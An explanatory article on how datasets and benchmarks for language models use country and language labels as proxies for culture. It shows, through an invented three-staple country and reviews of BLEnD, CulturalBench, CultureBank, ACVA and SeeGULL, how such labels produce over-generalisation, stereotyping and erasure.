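# National culture labels in language datasets: stereotyping and over-generalisation

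## How a country becomes a culture label in a dataset

Many datasets that describe people's customs identify whose customs they are with a country label, a field that records culture as a nationality, such as "Indian" or "Chinese". Each entry then ties a food, a habit or a value to that country. AI developers use these entries to train and test language models, and to adapt the models' output to particular audiences. The label works well for some facts, but for many others it attributes a trait to every citizen of a country when only some of them have it.

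### Language models and cultural data

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text, its training set, and uses them to produce new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires broad abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which might contain radiological images or questions and answers about table manners. Many of the tests they run along the way are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking. The answer marked as correct is called the gold answer.

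Developers want cultural data because fluent language is not enough to serve a reader well. In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (natural language processing), Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) argued that cultures also differ in what people take for granted, care to talk about and value. Their example is the beer review, which is often used to test whether software can tell praise from complaint. Such reviews mean little where nobody drinks beer, and may offend where religion forbids it. Developers also have a commercial reason to want this data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), about 80 percent of people do not speak English as their primary language, and India is the second-largest market for the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says that localisation, the adaptation of content to a particular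 audience or place, should involve local languages and accents, local laws, and "cultural norms and values".

Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they measure something that stands in for it, called a cultural proxy. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on large language models (LLMs) and found that none explicitly defined culture. In practice, each team's choice of dataset determined what culture meant in its study. The survey distinguishes demographic proxies, which identify groups of people by region, language, religion or age, from semantic proxies, which cover parts of life such as food or kinship. A dataset of Indonesian festivals combines the two. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider using proxies sensible because a single, usable definition of culture is hard to find. They ask only that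 researchers be open about which proxy they have used.

### From one person's habit to a gold answer

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of facts about daily life. At least two native annotators (people who write or label data) from each of 16 countries and regions supplied 10 to 15 questions per topic. The team discarded questions that fitted only one country and turned the rest into templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each place then answered, giving up to three short answers each.

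Because the question is worded "in your country", the parent has to estimate what is common among millions of strangers instead of reporting a habit from the family's own kitchen.

One or two annotators from each country then removed nonsensical answers, grouped different wordings of the same answer and counted the votes. The tally goes under the country's name, regardless of where in the country the parent lives. Myung and colleagues used the tallies to score models on two kinds of question. A short answer was correct if it matched any answer the annotators had given. In multiple-choice questions, only the answer with the most votes was correct, and the wrong options came from other countries' answers. On average, only 3.16 of the five annotators who answered a question gave the top answer. The team acknowledges as a limitation that the five sometimes came from the same locality.

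Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule in *CulturalBench*, where an answer needed four votes out of five. They also let annotators tick several answers, because both "spoon" and "chopsticks" may be correct for a question about the utensils Chinese people use. Of more than 3,000 questions, 1,696 remained, and 142 of those had more than one correct answer. The threshold protects the benchmark against mistakes, but it can reject a question on which a country's people really do disagree, just as it rejects a badly written one.

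Other datasets draw less directly on individuals. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 320 papers that contribute cultural datasets and found that researchers also used websites, value surveys and text generated by language models, often with people checking the result. Whatever an entry's source, a developer can fine-tune a model on it, hold it out as a test question, or build it into a product that adapts content by country.

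### An invented country with three staple foods

The country in this example and all its numbers are invented. It has ten million people. The staple food is rice on the river plain, where 45 percent of them live, maize in the hills, where 30 percent live, and cassava on the coast, where 25 percent live. To keep the sums simple, everyone eats their own region's staple and names it when asked about the country's staple.

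A dataset builder who could ask all ten million people would find that rice is the most common answer and enter it as the gold answer, even though 5.5 million people, or 55 percent, eat something else. A builder who asks only five people, drawn at random, may not even find that rice is the most common answer.

| Region and staple | Share of population | Chance of getting the most votes outright | Chance that none of the five names it |
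|---|---|---|---|
| River plain, rice | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| Hills, maize | 30% | 16% | 17% |
| Coast, cassava | 25% | 10% | 24% |

Maize or cassava becomes the national staple in more than a quarter of draws, and two staples tie for the lead in the remaining third. If all five annotators come from one coastal town, cassava gets all five votes, and the agreement looks like strong evidence. Requiring at least four votes would mean discarding the question about 82 percent of the time, unless the annotators knew about the other regions and ticked all three staples.

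A training set of a thousand raw answers about a country's staple food might contain about 450 mentions of rice, 300 of maize and 250 of cassava. Merging them into the most common answer leaves one line, which pairs the country with rice. A model may have learned about the other staples from its pre-training text, but fine-tuning on this line can only push it towards answering "rice" to everybody, including the 55 percent for whom that is wrong.

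Suppose 100 residents, in proportion to the population, each say where they live and ask what the staple is there, and a benchmark marks every reply against "rice". A model that always replies "rice" scores 100 although it is right for only 45 residents, while a model that gives each resident the correct regional answer scores 45. A developer who goes by the score will choose the worse model. BLEnD's more lenient short-answer rule would accept "maize" if at least one annotator had named it, but it would also accept "maize" as an answer for the coast.

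If a recipe app uses the same entry, a user who selects the country in the settings and asks for a traditional family dinner gets rice. If everyone in the country used the app, it would present another region's dinner to 5.5 million people as their own.

### Three different errors

"People in this country eat rice" is an over-generalisation because it applies to a whole group something that is true of only part of it. Changing "people" to "many people" would fix the sentence.

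A stereotype is harder to correct because it is a fixed association between a group and an attribute that people or software apply to the group's members whether or not it fits them. If a user tells the app that she comes from the hills and cooks with maize, and the app keeps suggesting rice because of her nationality, it is applying the stereotype despite direct evidence against it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and treating the shared trait as a sign of authenticity. A story that uses a bowl of rice to prove that a family is really from the country would fit this definition, and it would make a maize-eating family look less genuine. The definition also covers neutral and flattering stereotypes.

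Erasure is the absence of a group or practice from data or output presented as covering it. Here maize and cassava are missing from a dataset that its makers present as a guide to the country's food. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) also require an expectation about what the data should reflect, so a dataset presented only as river-plain cooking does not erase cassava. They further require that the omission help to reproduce an undesirable social or historical pattern. The omission would meet this condition if coastal people had long been shut out of national life, but probably not if one annotator had forgotten these foods and there was no such history.

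Over-generalisation and omission can each occur without the other. An entry reading "rice, staple of 45 percent" does not over-generalise, but it leaves out two regions. If the entry lists all three staples, it leaves nobody out, yet an app could still offer rice to the woman from the hills. The two errors also reinforce each other. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) describes a cycle in which missing sub-populations give rise to stereotypes, which lead to further omissions.

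A national average can be accurate without describing any region well. Suppose people on the plain eat 14 rice meals a week, people in the hills eat four and people on the coast eat two. If the average across the whole population is eight, every region differs from it by at least four meals.

The label still carries information. If we know nothing else about a person from this country, rice is the best single guess for their staple food. If only 5 percent of people in a neighbouring country eat rice as their staple, someone from the invented country is nine times as likely to do so. Some facts also hardly vary within a country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) used countries as proxies for culture in a test built mainly on measurement units and currency, which are standard within each country. For example, the same temperature should appear as 104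 °F for an American user and 40 °C for a French one.

### Labels by language

Sorting by language instead of country runs into the same difficulty. Culture varies greatly within languages, as Hershcovich and colleagues stress, and a fairly uniform culture can also span several languages, as in the Nordic countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which may come from a doctor in Spain, a health worker in a Mexican village or someone ill in Argentina, each with different clinical norms and resources. Language remains the default proxy because every question is in some language, while the asker's health system and beliefs usually go unstated.

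*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark for equating Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. It also criticises other benchmarks for entries that begin "In Chinese culture". The word "Chinese" may refer to citizens of a state, speakers of several distinct languages, or people of Chinese descent anywhere in the world.

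A language label can be less accurate than a country label. Suppose the invented country shares its language with a neighbour of 30 million people who all eat wheat. Wheat is then the staple of 75 percent of the 40 million speakers, and rice's share drops to about 11 percent. The language would be labelled with wheat as its staple, which is wrong for all ten million people in the invented country. How much this matters in practice depends on the pair of countries. Myung and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-4, the best model in their 2024 tests, differed by about 32 percentage points between South and North Korean questions, but by only about four points between questions for Spain and Mexico.

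### Why builders choose the country

*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) groups people by country and notes that this is the norm in the field. The reasons are largely practical, since much of the available evidence is already sorted by country. The World Values Survey, a recurring international poll of beliefs and values, draws a nationally representative sample in each country. For its 2017–2022 round it set an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 where the population was below two million, and asked for at least 1,500 in very large countries such as China, the United States, Russia and Brazil. These samples are large enough to describe a country but can be too small to describe its regions. If 1,500 people were spread over 30 equally populous provinces, each province would have 50, and under simple random sampling a percentage based on 50 people has a margin of error of up to about 14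 points either way.

Annotators are also recruited by country. Chiu and colleagues found theirs through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and selected them by nationality and by where they had mainly lived before the age of 18. The platform offered no finer sorting for most countries, but it did for the United Kingdom. When annotators living in England could not answer questions about Welsh customs, the team sent the questions to people living in Wales. The team could not do this for questions about a district of Bangladesh, a country with fewer than 30 active annotators on the platform.

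Users' devices also supply a country. Apple's archived guidance for developers describes a locale, the setting that controls date, currency and number formats, as identifying people with "similar cultural and linguistic expectations". Microsoft's *Locale names* lists codes that join a language to a country or region, such as de-AT for German in Austria. Finer codes exist, including one for Valencian in Spain, but a recipe app cannot use de-AT to determine whether a phone's owner lives in Vienna or the Tyrol. Companies also negotiate localisation with governments. OpenAI's programme OpenAI for Countries is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia.

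Researchers who use country as a label for culture often acknowledge that it is a compromise. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) calls the choice pragmatic, given the datasets available, and acknowledges that it flattens diversity within countries. The same method could use regions or communities as labels if the data were available. Collecting such data is slow and expensive, but a few projects have done it for datasets that carry a country's name. For IndQA, its benchmark on India, OpenAI worked with 261 experts from across the country, who wrote questions in 12 languages and tied them to their own regions and specialties.

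## The argument that national labels collect stereotypes

Writing questions region by region, as OpenAI did for IndQA, narrows the group that each entry describes. Some scholars object to such entries however small the group, arguing that a list of facts about a people mainly records what others notice and repeat about them. They draw on anthropology and the linguistics of social signs, and psychological experiments on sentences such as "Italians eat pasta" help test their argument.

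### From trait lists to practice and dispute

Early anthropologists often described a people by listing its traits, such as foods, tools and marriage rules. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues recount how the discipline moved away from this. Franz Boas rejected any ranking of cultures and wanted to explain each one through its own history and circumstances. The paper cites the same 1911 book both for this criticism of trait lists and as an early example of them, so Boas's place in this history is unclear. Erving Goffman studied how people perform social roles in everyday encounters. In 1973 Clifford Geertz called culture "webs of significance" and asked for "thick description", an account of what an act means to the people involved.

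A trait list for the invented country would record that hill families eat maize. A thick description might add that they serve rice to guests because it costs more, and that one grandmother thinks this is showing off. A recipe app would need those details to suggest the right dinner.

Gupta and Ferguson applied the criticism to the nation in 1992. They argued that nation-states are political constructions with a history of colonisation, economic change and movement across borders, so there is no reason to expect customs to stop at a border. Other anthropologists treat disagreement as a basic part of cultural life. On their view, a benchmark that keeps only the majority answer about the national dish leaves out the minority's answers and also hides that people argue about the question. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore want benchmark designers to record such disputes and to accept more than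 one answer as correct.

The criticism rests on theory and a close reading of 20 benchmarks, without new measurements. It gives good reasons to think that a country label leaves out much about a culture. But it does not show that the traits the label does capture are stereotypes, because a list of traits could be incomplete and still accurate.

### "Pop", "soda" and talk about other people

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue for that stronger conclusion in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They examine datasets that software compiles from social media posts and web pages in which people discuss cultures. Entries roughly follow the pattern "In [cultural group], [belief] is widely accepted", and each links a belief to the group it brings to mind. Linguists call such a link indexical. A word, accent or dish indexes a group when it leads others to place a person in that group.

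Their example is the word for a fizzy drink, which Midwestern Americans may call "pop" where others say "soda". When a customer orders a pop, the waiter can guess where she comes from. This is a first-order index, because using the word is evidence of membership. Over time people notice the link and talk about it, until even Americans who have never visited the Midwest know that Midwesterners say "pop", and a screenwriter can use the word to give a character a home town. The association has then become a higher-order index, which counts as cultural knowledge in its own right. In a dataset, the habit would belong under "Midwest" and the belief about it under "United States", because Americans in general hold that belief.

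Software that mines discussions for information about a culture mostly finds people's beliefs about it. Someone who has just moved to the Midwest might post about the local word for a drink, which a Midwesterner has no reason to mention when ordering one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such datasets primarily capture the stereotypes of the people who wrote the text, and only incidentally the cultures they wrote about. If the data comes from travellers' posts about culture shock, an entry labelled "Japanese" may mainly reflect how the travellers see Japan.

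The method also misses whatever people don't think is worth mentioning, and people can keep repeating a description after the habits behind it have changed. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. That image dates from when Pittsburgh was an industrial city with a working class of immigrant descent, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

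Zhou and colleagues take the word "stereotype" from the linguist William Labov, who used it to mean a form of speech that people comment on. A stereotype in this sense can be accurate. A mined entry becomes a stereotype in the more familiar sense only when an app applies it to users regardless of whether it fits them. Zhou and colleagues first write that mining "can only learn stereotypes" and later that it does so "primarily". The weaker claim is easier to defend. People would hardly have started talking about the word "pop" if nobody said it, and Zhou and colleagues accept that higher-order knowledge is useful for this reason.

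### What people infer from "Italians eat pasta"

"Italians eat pasta" is a generic sentence, or generic: it makes a claim about a kind without specifying how many of its members the claim covers. That number can be a poor guide to whether a generic sounds true. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, point out that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true although fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do. "Ducks are female" sounds false, unlike "ducks lay eggs", although more ducks are female than lay eggs. These textbook examples may exaggerate the point, because Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, surveyed people about several of them and found that they agreed with some less than linguists had assumed.

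One explanation is that generics pick out what sets a group apart. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes a simple measure of how acceptable the sentence "Gs are f" is:

assertability = P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

The score is the share of the group that has the trait, minus its share in comparable groups. In an invented country, 45 percent of people eat rice as their staple, compared with 5 percent next door, so "people here eat rice" scores 0.40. If 90 percent of people in both countries cook with onions, "people here cook with onions" scores zero. If people favour high-scoring claims when they talk about nations, they will repeat the rice claim, which is wrong for most of the country, more readily than the onion claim, which is right for nearly everyone.

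Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) compared how common a trait must be for people to accept a generic statement with how common people assume the trait is when they read one. They used invented animals so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Some participants read "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Their estimates averaged about 95 percent. Others were told that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of lorches had purple feathers, and then judged whether the same sentence was true. The mean of the percentages at which a participant answered "true" was, on average, about 70 percent, and some participants accepted the sentence even at 10 percent. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), in *Children’s Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, found the same pattern in preschoolers.

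Cella and colleagues tested whether this also happens with groups of people. In four studies with 665 American adults, some participants read generic sentences about invented peoples on a large island who "sleep under trees" or "have large tonsils". The studies compared how widespread participants thought a trait was after reading such a sentence with how widespread it had to be for them to accept the sentence. The gap was as large for people as for animals. In a side experiment, other participants learned only that three members of a group had a trait, without reading a generic sentence. They expected the trait to be less widespread among people than among animals. Participants who read generic sentences in the main studies gave equally high estimates for both. All of them knew only what the experimenters told them about the groups, whereas a reader who has lived in Italy has better evidence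 about what Italians eat.

The idea that generics make people see a trait as part of a group's inner nature has less support. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review the evidence on both sides in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*. In a 2012 experiment, adults and children read about an invented people called Zarpies. Those who read generic sentences were more likely than those who read about individual Zarpies to think that an adopted Zarpie child would take after its birth mother. But Hoicka and colleagues (2021) found that generics led people to expect the trait in a new Zarpie but not to think it was inborn, and that sentences with words such as "most" had the same effect. Noyes and Keil (2019) found that generics suggested an inner essence only when the trait was biological, such as growing a beard. For entries about food, over-generalisation is therefore the better-supported worry.

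### Whether "most" repairs the sentence

An obvious fix is to write "most Italians eat pasta". This seemed to work in the 2010 experiment, where participants on average took "most" to mean 78 percent and accepted it at 76.9 percent. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal object in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that the scoring may have hidden a gap between the two figures. Anyone who takes "most" to mean more than half will answer "true" at 70 and 90 percent and score 80, even though they would also accept "most" at 51 percent.

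Reuter and colleagues asked some participants for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and others for the percentage the sentence conveyed. In their study of harmless traits, with 114 participants, the two answers differed by around 10 percentage points for sentences with "most", "some", "usually" or "typically". Bare generics, which have no such word, showed no significant gap in that study, but they did in a second study of dangerous traits, with 104 participants.

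These results undermine the claim that only generics mislead in this way. Adding "most" still helps, because participants gave clearly lower estimates for sentences with "most" than for bare ones. The earlier finding also remains relevant to dataset work, because an annotator checking a ready-made entry is in much the same position as the participants who judged a given sentence, some of whom accepted it on weak evidence. Asking for a minimum percentage forces people to think about the number.

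The quantifier may also get lost. *Remembering Generalizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,189 adults heard 16 statements about Zarpies. Depending on the group, the statements began with "all", "most" or "some", were generic, or were about a specific Zarpie. Participants recalled them a week later, and some also recalled them immediately. They turned quantified statements into generics more often than the reverse. In all 615 cases where someone dropped the quantifier in the immediate test, they also failed to recall the correct one a week later. The bias was no stronger after a week, which suggests that people lose the quantifier when they first store the sentence. They can also overlook it while it is in front of them. In *Do ducks lay eggs*, a study from Princeton University, many participants judged even "all ducks lay eggs" to be true, though fewer than accepted "ducks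 lay eggs". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains such errors by arguing that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, and that quantifiers take extra effort.

A database field that reads "staple of 45 percent" stays accurate until a person or a model turns it into a sentence. Reporting what particular respondents did, in the past tense, may also help. Participants in *Generics in science communication* judged past-tense scientific conclusions to be less general and more credible than generics, although earlier work with laypeople had found no difference in how general the two seemed.

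Speakers can often avoid the problem without such devices. According to *Generics and Quantified Generalizations*, people who want to be helpful reliably choose a sentence that conveys roughly what share of a group has the trait. Many generics in ordinary text may therefore be sound. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo, Allaway and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 2,873 naturally occurring generic and quantified sentences, and reports that about 20 percent of the generics analysed expressed weak generalisations. A dataset template removes the speaker's choice, because every entry takes the same form whether it is true of 95 percent of people or 45 percent.

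### Asking people about themselves

Zhou and colleagues limit their argument to text in which people discuss cultures. It does not apply directly to a person's answer to "What did you eat yesterday?", or to the World Values Survey, which asks people about their own beliefs and values. BLEnD is a mixed case because natives answer questions about their country as a whole. An insider probably knows more than a traveller, but the answer may still reflect the country's reputation.

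The invented country shows how much this could matter. Suppose half the people in the hills and on the coast name rice when asked about the country as a whole, because everyone associates the country with rice. Rice then gets 72.5 percent of the answers instead of 45 percent. Under a rule that requires four votes out of five, it becomes the gold answer in 58 percent of draws, up from 13 percent. Nobody's diet has changed, but the shared cliché now looks like a well-established fact because it has passed a high threshold.

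Asking people only about their own habits would remove this effect, but labelling the most common answer with their nationality would still over-generalise. AlKhamissi and colleagues identify three faults: using the nation as a proxy, relying on a few annotators, and using rating scales for moral questions. They treat these as separate, so correcting one leaves the others in place.

People's answers may also depend on who is asking. Zhou and colleagues cite research on Asian American high-school students who used a "foreign speaker" style both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock classmates. An annotator answering a foreign researcher on behalf of a whole nation might likewise emphasise what seems typical, but neither paper tests this.

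### Western defaults and the case for localisation

Even a crude label can reveal that a system works badly outside the West. Hershcovich and colleagues contrast a dataset devoted entirely to pizza with one that tests whether models recognise vada, an Indian food. Native speakers chose the concepts and images for the second dataset, and about a quarter of the concepts from its sample of non-Western cultures had no counterpart in WordNet, a standard database of English concepts. A model that recognises pizza but not vada has a gap in its knowledge as long as some people in India eat vada, even if millions never do. But suggesting vada to a user because she is Indian means assuming that she eats it.

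AlKhamissi and colleagues also keep the nation as one layer of identity, alongside local, diasporic and transnational ones. They consider it useful for some purposes, such as meeting regulatory needs.

Zhou and colleagues also think the field is far from building systems with general cultural competence, and that many current projects would do better to aim for localisation. They note that software companies produced versions of their programs for different countries long before machine translation became good. Localisation requires a developer to specify the task and the audience, and both affect which differences matter. A recipe app might offer ingredient substitutions that suit a user's culture. A health chatbot might do better to avoid assumptions about a patient's culture, and differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

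Developers would still have to draw boundaries. A website that offers "Spanish" rarely lets users choose a regional variety, and Zhou and colleagues consider this partly an ideological decision and want developers to make it openly. Their proposal also works best for narrow products. The developer of a recipe app can find out that some users live in the hills and ask them which staple they cook with. But a general chatbot has too many audiences and tasks for its developer to list in advance, so it has to ask each user or fall back on a proxy such as the country.

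## What audits of cultural datasets have found

Several teams have read cultural datasets, or the papers that introduce them, to find out what the builders treat as a culture and whose answers the entries record. Some counted the proxies for culture used across dozens or hundreds of papers, while others examined individual questions and their gold answers.

### How often a country stands for a culture

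Adilazuarda and colleagues labelled 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 by their proxy for culture. They report that 37 used a geographical region, 35 used language and 17 used both. It isn't clear whether the first two figures include the 17. If they do, 55 papers used at least one of these proxies; otherwise 89 did. "Region" here covers countries, larger blocs such as the Middle East and, rarely, smaller places. One team studied Jakarta because they found it hard to define a general culture even within Indonesia. Adilazuarda and colleagues also think that Western debates about diversity shape which social categories researchers choose, so researchers tend to overlook others, such as caste.

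Zhou and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, a sample they describe as illustrative, and found that 36 percent used nationality as a proxy for culture. They also recorded the limitations that each paper acknowledged. The most common, in 40 percent of papers, was covering too few cultures. Only 16 papers (28 percent) acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group, and eight (14 percent) listed the risk of collecting stereotypes as cultural knowledge. These figures depend partly on how openly researchers report weaknesses, since a team can use a coarse label without acknowledging the problem.

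The newest count, by Chakraborty and colleagues, gave quite different results. They classified 378 papers, more than half of them from 2025, and found that 72.8 percent used language as the main proxy, 22.2 percent used a country or region, and 5 percent used something else. These figures are not good evidence that researchers are moving away from country labels, because the collection includes many papers on translation and on how people use language, where language is the obvious unit. Chakraborty and colleagues also gave each paper a single main proxy, whereas the 2024 survey allowed two. They searched mainly in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research in computational linguistics, so they may have missed work published elsewhere. Coverage of individual countries is thin even in this large collection. Among the 50 papers that used places as a proxy and compared no more than ten of them,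 70 of the 79 places appeared in five papers or fewer.

### Six faults in a handpicked set of benchmarks

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* reviews 20 benchmarks and identifies six recurring faults. This comes closer to assessing the quality of the resulting entries than counting proxies, which can't measure it.

One fault is bias in the source material. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, inherits the biases of Reddit, where Western, urban men are over-represented. Another fault is treating nation states as cultures. The paper's examples include SeaExam, a test on Southeast Asia that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, though in that case a separate label for each country would be an improvement. A third fault is letting a few annotators represent a whole group. LLM-GLOBE, which scores models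 on a scheme of cultural values, rarely reports who its annotators were, so readers can't tell whose views those are.

The other three concern the form of the questions and answers. MoralBench reduces ethical judgement to consensus scores, using a psychological theory based on samples of Western, educated and relatively rich people. In NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries, the majority vote counts as the correct answer. CulturalAtlas reduces customs to trivia by leaving out the circumstances in which people follow them.

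A summary table marks each benchmark's faults. It has 21 rows rather than 20, with six marks for treating nations as cultures and 16 for relying on a few annotators. The marks do not always match the text. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise LLM-GLOBE over its annotators in the text but not in the table. CulturalBench has no mark for nationality or assumed consensus, even though its builders recruited annotators by nationality and kept only questions with a clear majority answer.

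The six marked benchmarks out of 21 are not an estimate of how often cultural benchmarks equate a nation with a culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand to show a range of approaches, and they left out several datasets that they credit with making room for more perspectives. Some of the benchmarks they included, such as BOLD, a test of bias in generated biographies, do not describe national cultures.

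### What happens to a minority answer

Myung and colleagues kept minority answers in BLEnD and published the vote count for each answer, so anyone using the dataset can see whether the top answer got five votes or two. When an annotator chose "I don't know", however, the team discarded the response and collected another. This happened about once per question on average, and nearly twice per question in Northern Nigeria. Some of these annotators may have come from places where the custom in question is unfamiliar, but the final answers don't reflect that.

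BLEnD also includes three regions within countries: West Java in Indonesia, Assam in India, and Northern Nigeria. Only West Java can be compared with its country, because the dataset has no national set of answers for India or Nigeria. West Java and Indonesia were among the pairs with the most similar answers, as were the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. The country label therefore seems to lose less information about West Java than its critics might expect, although the comparison only counts shared words in the English versions of the answers.

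Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that asking what young people in Spain usually drink in a nightclub calls for a generic answer, which easily becomes a cliché. They add that questions reused across countries may not fit, citing a BLEnD question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate the holiday. They support both objections with only a handful of quoted questions. Myung and colleagues, who built BLEnD, had told their question writers to avoid stereotypes. They also let annotators choose "not applicable to our culture", which ought to cover the Thanksgiving question.

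For CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues asked annotators to think of scenarios from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues. An AI assistant turned each scenario into a question with four options, and the annotator could then revise the question to make it harder for a model. In a later vote, an option needed support from four out of five people to count as correct, so a popular answer could be marked wrong. If four people ticked "chopsticks" and three ticked "spoon", a model that accepted "spoon" would lose the point.

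Chiu and colleagues found a sign that the surviving answers lean towards a country's best-known associations. They ignored the questions and always picked the option that software scored as closest in meaning to the country's name. This was correct 40.4 percent of the time, against 25 percent for random guessing. The result may partly reflect how people and the AI assistant wrote the wrong options. An answer can also be closely associated with a country and still be true.

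The third dataset, *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), takes its statements from online comments rather than annotators' answers. It began with about 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts that carried the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". Zhou and colleagues regard this kind of talk about cultures mainly as a record of stereotypes. One model picked out the relevant comments, and another extracted the cultural group and its behaviour. Software then grouped similar statements, such as "Japanese do not tip service staff" and "In Japan, people do not give tips". The team dropped groups of fewer than five statements, and a model summarised each remaining group as one entry. Applying the same method to Reddit brought the total to about 23,000 entries.

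Each entry has an agreement score, which makes it more informative than an assertion without one. Its label can also be narrower than a country, such as "Californian" or "Asian American". But the score measures agreement among people who happened to comment, and there were often few of them. Of the 1,169 TikTok entries set aside for testing, 924 rested on 20 statements or fewer.

Shi and colleagues had four people check a sample of 200 entries. Because personal reports are hard to verify, the checkers looked for related information online instead of judging whether each entry was true. They found some for 93.3 percent of the TikTok entries, but a widely repeated stereotype would pass the same test.

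Suppose that in the invented country with three staple foods, three annotators name rice, one names maize and one names cassava. BLEnD would keep all three answers with their counts, while CulturalBench would probably drop the question. CultureBank would include cassava only if it had at least five mentions, so this would depend on how many people who know the coast post about its food.

### Arabic culture as a single label

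A cultural label can cover more than one country. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, criticises datasets that assume more than 420 million people share a single Arabic culture. The clearest cases come from the Arabic Cultural Value Alignment benchmark (ACVA). One of OpenAI's GPT models wrote more than 8,000 statements for it on 50 topics, and a model taking the test must judge each one true or false.

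One statement reads "In the Arabic culture, men and women can sit together in cafes", and its gold answer is "false". Keleg objects that this answer assumes men and women are separated in public places, which is not the case in all Arab countries. A model that answers "true" because mixed cafés are common in Beirut would be marked wrong.

Another statement, "Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity", has the gold answer "true". This leaves out Christian Arabs, a significant minority in Lebanon and Egypt, and Muslims who do not see their religion as central to their identity. Keleg suggests that a quantifier such as "most Arabs" would make the statement more precise. That would largely fix it, but the café statement needs to name a country more than it needs a quantifier, because the right answer differs between countries.

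CIDAR is a dataset of instructions and answers for fine-tuning Arabic models. Speakers of different varieties of Arabic edited it by hand, partly to replace foreign names with Arabic ones. Keleg considers most of the edited dataset culturally representative, but picks out two questions from the related multiple-choice set, CIDAR-MCQ-100.

| Question | Options | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest men's clothing for a family gathering | Casual trousers and a T-shirt; shorts and a polo shirt; formal shirt and trousers; jellabiya and ghutra (a long robe and a headcloth) | Jellabiya and ghutra |
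| I ate kabsa using | A fork; a spoon; my hand; a knife | My hand |

Both answers fit some Arab countries, mostly in the Gulf, and Keleg considers them incorrect for others. The clothing question is worse because nothing in it indicates a Gulf setting, and a man in Cairo or Tunis might well wear a shirt and trousers to see his family. The second question mentions kabsa, a Gulf speciality of spiced rice and meat, which at least suggests where the meal takes place, though some diners in the Gulf use a spoon.

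Keleg calls these two examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how common such questions are. CIDAR's creators had already acknowledged that contributors' views could bias the answers. A broader, earlier analysis by Keleg and others covered 15 Arabic datasets whose builders had assigned texts to annotators at random, regardless of which dialects the annotators spoke. Annotators agreed less on more dialectal texts. Cultural differences may explain part of this, but so may the difficulty of understanding another dialect.

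A country label would improve both ACVA and the CIDAR questions. Keleg points to AraDiCE-Culture, which has 30 questions for each of six Arab countries. A question about men's clothing in Tunisia would still not account for differences of class, age and region, but its gold answer would no longer have to be correct for Riyadh too.

### The same association as a fact and as a harm

Some researchers collect associations between peoples and traits so that developers can stop models from repeating them. To build *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) gave language models two known stereotypes at a time and had them generate more, each pairing a group with an attribute. The models produced almost 81,000 candidate pairs. For each region of the world, the team selected up to 1,000, favouring attributes that the models linked to one group in particular, and showed each selected pair to three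 annotators living in that region.

For SeeGULL, three annotators judged whether each pair of a group and an attribute reflected a commonly held opinion, regardless of whether they shared it. The dataset counts a pair as a stereotype if at least one annotator said yes, which gives 7,750 stereotypes about 179 national groups. All three annotators agreed on 1,171 of these. The dataset also covers groups from American and Indian states.

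SeeGULL and CultureBank both link groups to attributes, and both teams used models to produce the entries. The people who checked the entries looked for evidence that an idea was in circulation, not that it was true. Chakraborty and colleagues classify both datasets as computational representations of culture, but they also place CultureBank under cultural knowledge and SeeGULL under safety and harm reduction.

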